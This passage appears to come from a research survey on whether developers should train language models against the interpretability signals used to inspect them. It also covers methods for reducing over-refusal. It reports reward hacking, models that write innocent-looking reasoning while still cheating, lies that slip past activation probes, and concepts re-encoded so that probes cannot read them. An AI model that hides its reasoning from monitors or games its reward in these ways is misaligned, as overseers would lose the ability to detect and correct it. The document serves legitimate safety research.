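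A narrower approach changes only the part of the model responsible for mistaken refusals. *$C$-$\Delta\Theta$* (2026), a paper on selective refusal, cites a method by Wang and colleagues that ablates a single vector to reduce such refusals. This can work only to the extent that mistaken refusals have their own direction, because ablating a direction they share with correct refusals will weaken both.

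*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports very little over-refusal for SafeMoE-XL, a model that uses safety routing. SafeMoE-XL refused 1.86% of 913 harmless prompts from the hard part of OR-Bench, compared with 1.33% for Mistral-7B, a difference of about five prompts. The automated check compares the opening of each reply with standard refusals, so it would probably miss gibberish, the main problem with Mistral's retrained circuit breakers. Mistral also already refuses very little, and the method might behave differently on a more cautious model.

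Kim and colleagues' method, TARS, trains a model to reason about a request before answering. It scores only the model's text, but it addresses the same difficulty of telling harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. After a short round of fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, the model practises on 2,000 prompts through reinforcement learning. The reward depends on the type of prompt:

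- **Harmful prompts.** A moderation system gives the answer a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. The reward is 1 if the score is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus the score, so an answer that scores 0.3 earns 0.7.
- **Harmless prompts.** A separate model rates how well the answer completes the task, so an unnecessary refusal earns little.

When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the model quickly learned to earn the full reward with short refusals, and it refused harmless requests too. Adding ordinary harmless prompts prevented this. Adding suspicious-looking harmless prompts from the easier part of OR-Bench reduced these refusals further while preserving safety. These prompts serve much the same purpose as XSTest in the circuit breakers' retain set, but here training rewards useful answers instead of penalizing changes to activations.

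The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model balanced resisting attacks with answering harmless requests better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama with circuit breakers did, on both XSTest and WildChat. GCG attack prompts and XSTest's harmless requests were also farther apart in its activations than in those of models trained on the same prompts in other ways. This separation was present before the model began to reason, so the training seems to have changed how it represents the request.

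Unlike circuit breakers, TARS requires the model to write out its reasoning every time, which makes responses longer. On a set of harmful and borderline requests, the reasoning averaged 290 tokens for hate speech and 457 for questions that call for professional advice.

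## Should developers train on the signals they use to inspect models?

Developers inspect a model's activations for signs of deception and other behaviour that its answers don't show. Training against a probe could make the probe useless for this purpose without removing the behaviour. This would be a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. Tests of the model's answers can reveal lost ability and extra refusals, but they may miss this problem.

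### The case for leaving the signals alone

*The Most Forbidden Technique* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2025) argues that developers should train only on a model's output, and not on what an interpretability technique shows about how the model produced it, because they need that technique to find out when the model is misbehaving. The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the same argument in 2022, writing that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts partly favours better thoughts and partly favours bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

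Mowshowitz's main evidence comes from OpenAI's experiments with chains of thought. OpenAI used a monitor to look for reward hacking in a model's written reasoning and made its verdict part of the reward. At first this produced more capable agents that hacked no more than before, so a short experiment can look like a success. With further training, the agents wrote innocent-looking reasoning and hacked anyway. Mowshowitz argues that not cheating is an easier way to satisfy the monitor than fooling it, so agents learn it first.

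Chains of thought are text, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about activations. Cundy and Gleave's work is more direct evidence, since their models learned to tell lies that a probe on activations missed.

Mowshowitz extends the rule to indirect pressure. A developer might never reward a model for passing the monitor, but still repair every training task on which the monitor catches cheating. The tasks that still allow cheating will then be those where the monitor missed it. OpenAI raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it.

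Taken this broadly, the rule is almost impossible to follow, because even rejecting a model after a bad audit selects for models that pass audits. The amount of selection pressure matters. Choosing one of eight finished models based on an audit uses at most three bits of information from the audit, since $\log_2 8 = 3$, whereas reinforcement learning can use a score from every answer over thousands of updates.

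### The case for training on them

Goodfire, an interpretability company, takes the opposite view. Its co-founder Thomas McGrath argues in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) that developers need more control over what a model learns from each example. In McGrath's example, a model trained on many arithmetic texts written in pirate talk gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate.

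To see what an example would teach, McGrath breaks the training signal down by SAE latent. If $d_k$ is the direction of latent $k$, $z_{k,t}$ its activation at token $t$, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream there, the latent's share over $T$ tokens is

$$a_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{k,t}\,(d_k\cdot g_t)$$

Labeling the latents turns this into a list of the concepts the example affects. A developer could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate talk. McGrath imagines a language model eventually making these choices for every example, guided by a written constitution.

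That is a plan, and McGrath says current techniques mostly shape fairly simple behaviours. McGrath also warns that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient will eventually fail, because the model will find another way to express the concept. Nadaf's gradient projection failed, which is consistent with this warning. But GRASP succeeded using directions taken from the weights, which suggests that failure isn't inevitable, at least in short training runs.

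Fel and colleagues give an example of a requirement that training labels can't express. In their chest X-rays, every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and no other patient did, so a classifier could learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. An AI agent with no drain labels picked out SAE latents that seemed irrelevant to the diagnosis. Several versions of a penalty on relying on these latents raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of patients from 33.3% to at least 56.0%, the level reached with balanced data. The image encoder was frozen, though, so training could not make the drain harder for a probe to detect.

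Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on these methods in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). A developer may want a model to behave well for the right reasons, not just because it detects that it is being observed, and outputs alone may not show which is the case. Nanda adds that every training signal is an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, so developers need a specific reason to rule out training on activations.

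A commenter on Nanda's post argues that developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and then the activations, but if they train on activations and the warning signs disappear, they have no deeper signal left to check. The commenter also expects laboratories to adopt any useful method unless somebody has shown that it hides bad behaviour, which wrongly puts the burden of proof on the method's critics.

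Nanda replies that there are many ways to inspect activations. If training defeats a linear probe, a nonlinear probe might still work, and so might an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. Nanda has also seen no lie detector worth trusting, and so doubts that developers would lose much yet by training on one. But Cundy and Gleave's results show that a detector too unreliable for inspection is also a poor training signal.

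Fel and colleagues answer that each form of circumvention they found leaves a trace that a suitable monitor can detect. They concede that a model might use forms they haven't studied, such as spreading a concept over several layers or token positions.

### How the signal enters training

"Training on interpretability" covers methods with quite different risks. One difference is whether gradients pass through the probe. If a model $\pi_\theta$ writes an answer $\tau$ to a prompt $x$, and the probe's score $z$ adds a cost $\rho(z)$, the gradient of the expected cost has two parts:

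$$\nabla_\theta\,\omega = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\rho'(z)\,\nabla_\theta z\big]$$

The first part changes which answers the model writes. The second changes the score a given answer gets, so it can make a harmful answer look harmless. Using the score only as a reward removes the second part.

In Fel and colleagues' number puzzles, both approaches stopped the model from opening the forbidden file. The original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when gradients passed through the score, but stayed between 87% and 90% when they didn't. A newly trained probe reached 97–98% in every case.

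Even without those gradients, and with a frozen copy as the reader, a model can learn to write text that fools the probe. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), by the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, accepts Mowshowitz's rule for language models but defends a design modelled on the brain, which stores beliefs and desires separately. The reader inspects the beliefs, and its score changes only the desires, so training never directly pushes the beliefs to become unreadable. Byrnes later added a correction acknowledging a similar problem with this design. If the system happens on a deceptive plan that the reader misses, the reward will still teach it to repeat that plan.

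Updating the probe during training is more contentious. Nanda expects that repeatedly retraining it will eventually produce a model that no probe can read. So far the evidence from language models is against this. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues updated their probes after every training step, and new linear probes still worked about as well on the trained models as on the originals. The new probes scored 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fel and colleagues did a longer run of 400 updates, with gradients passing through the probe. The original probe ended at 0.30, which means it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, but new linear probes scored 0.83–0.87.

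Nanda's prediction did come true in Fel and colleagues' small network, where frequent updates drove the concept into a form that linear probes couldn't read. That network was trained with a hard projection, which blocked the concept completely even though the task required it. A penalty leaves the model some freedom to keep a concept and depend on it less. Nanda's account of when interventions work also helps explain the difference. Training favors whatever is easiest to learn, so an intervention works if getting around it is harder to learn than an acceptable alternative, such as writing insecure code without becoming malicious in general. If the task can't be done without the blocked concept, training will keep changing the model until it gets around the intervention.

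The fact that a retrained probe can still read a concept is also limited reassurance. Libon and colleagues tested their new probes on labelled examples from the same distribution as the training examples. A developer can't collect labelled examples of a kind of deception that nobody has recognised, and so can't train a new probe on them. The original probe might have generalised to that deception, so it matters whether the original probe still works after training, not just whether a new one can be trained.

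### Keeping a monitor in reserve

McGrath cites *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, for the plan to use interpretability as a test set, a final check that is never used in training. To reconcile this plan with training on activations, McGrath suggests using some tools for training and others for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly. A final test happens once before release, so it can use slow methods such as AI agents that investigate a model at length.

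The tools may not be independent enough for this. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful ones share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so training that defeats one could defeat others. McGrath has more hope for flexible tools such as activation oracles, but calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them on a frontier model.

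The forum post *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes stricter conditions. Developers would train on interpretability signals only at the end of training, with no capability training during or after that stage. They would run safety evaluations on the version from before that stage and make it as widely available as the new one. This would preserve a model for inspection that had not been trained on those signals. It would also rule out many of the methods that seem most useful, such as concept ablation and penalties on reward hacking, which have to act while the model is learning its task.

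### What developers disclose

The clearest public commitments concern chains of thought. OpenAI recommends against strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of frontier models, and Mowshowitz quotes Jeffrey Ladish as saying that Anthropic has said it follows the same policy.

Such a policy has proved difficult to follow. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes several lapses. One technical error exposed the reasoning of models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal, and went unnoticed for a long time. Another affected far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. For the earlier Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid this kind of training at all. Developers who commit to keeping a signal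 out of training therefore need a process for checking that it has stayed out.

The known uses of activations are mostly inspection and control. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes using activation probes to monitor for signs of concerning behaviour, along with SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that Anthropic announced it would secretly steer a released model in a narrow set of cases, to avoid helping users develop frontier models. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after a strong public reaction. Steering a finished model doesn't show that Anthropic trained it on activations.

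Nanda wrote in February 2026 that it would be very surprising if frontier laboratories soon started training on the signals they use to inspect models, because this would complicate highly optimised training systems. A commenter replied that the change would take a few days to implement. Nanda agreed that a probe score used only as a reward would be easier to add than the other methods. According to another comment, reward models, which laboratories have long used, are essentially linear probes on a network's last layer. But they usually process the text with a separate network, so they don't put the same pressure on the trained model's own activations.

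Goodfire sells a "model design environment" whose uses include interpretable training pipelines, but this doesn't show whether any frontier model now in use was trained on its own activations. Developers could answer that question by listing the internal signals that influenced training. Auditors would then know which inspection tools the training might have made less reliable.

### Which research should come first

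Work on held-out monitors is the most urgent, because it would help decide whether developers can train on a model's activations and still audit the result. McGrath proposes using separate tools for training and testing, and Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate detector out of training. Nanda asks whether training against a probe also breaks activation oracles. A good experiment would train a model with a known hidden behaviour against one tool, then test which other tools can still detect the behaviour.

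Adaptive evaluation comes next, since it helps determine whether to rely on a method that has passed ordinary tests. Nanda says it is a high priority to find out how dangerous these techniques are. In Nanda's view, showing that a model evades a probe would not be enough. Researchers would also have to show that the method fails at its purpose or damages an important tool. Fel and colleagues want to establish which kinds of evasion are possible in practice and the limits of detection. Nasr and colleagues' trained attackers offer a similar approach to testing defences against jailbreaks.

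Before using a method on a frontier model, a developer would also need results from larger models and longer runs. Fel and colleagues call this an open question. In their small network, nonlinear encoding developed more slowly than linear encoding, so a short run could miss it. McGrath reports that a probe reading a frozen copy held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. That is encouraging, but the result covers only one behaviour, hallucination.

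In reinforcement learning, developers can use a probe as a reward or as a penalty with gradients passing through the probe. Nanda asks how much harder a probe is to evade without those gradients, and Fel and colleagues' comparisons already favour the reward. McGrath adds that long answers are difficult because they contain a huge amount of information to interpret and can develop in a vast number of ways.

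Multi-layer constraints matter most to providers that have already decided to restrict what fine-tuning can change. Ustaomeroglu and Qu call for constraints on more directions, more layers or both, because misalignment returned when they penalised only 20 latents at one layer. Fel and colleagues' analysis of residual networks supports this: a projection fixes part of the output of only the last layer before it, so earlier layers can still write the concept back. McGrath says researchers also need to understand how the meaning of a model's features drifts during training, since a constraint on more layers would still fail if the features it targets came to represent something else.
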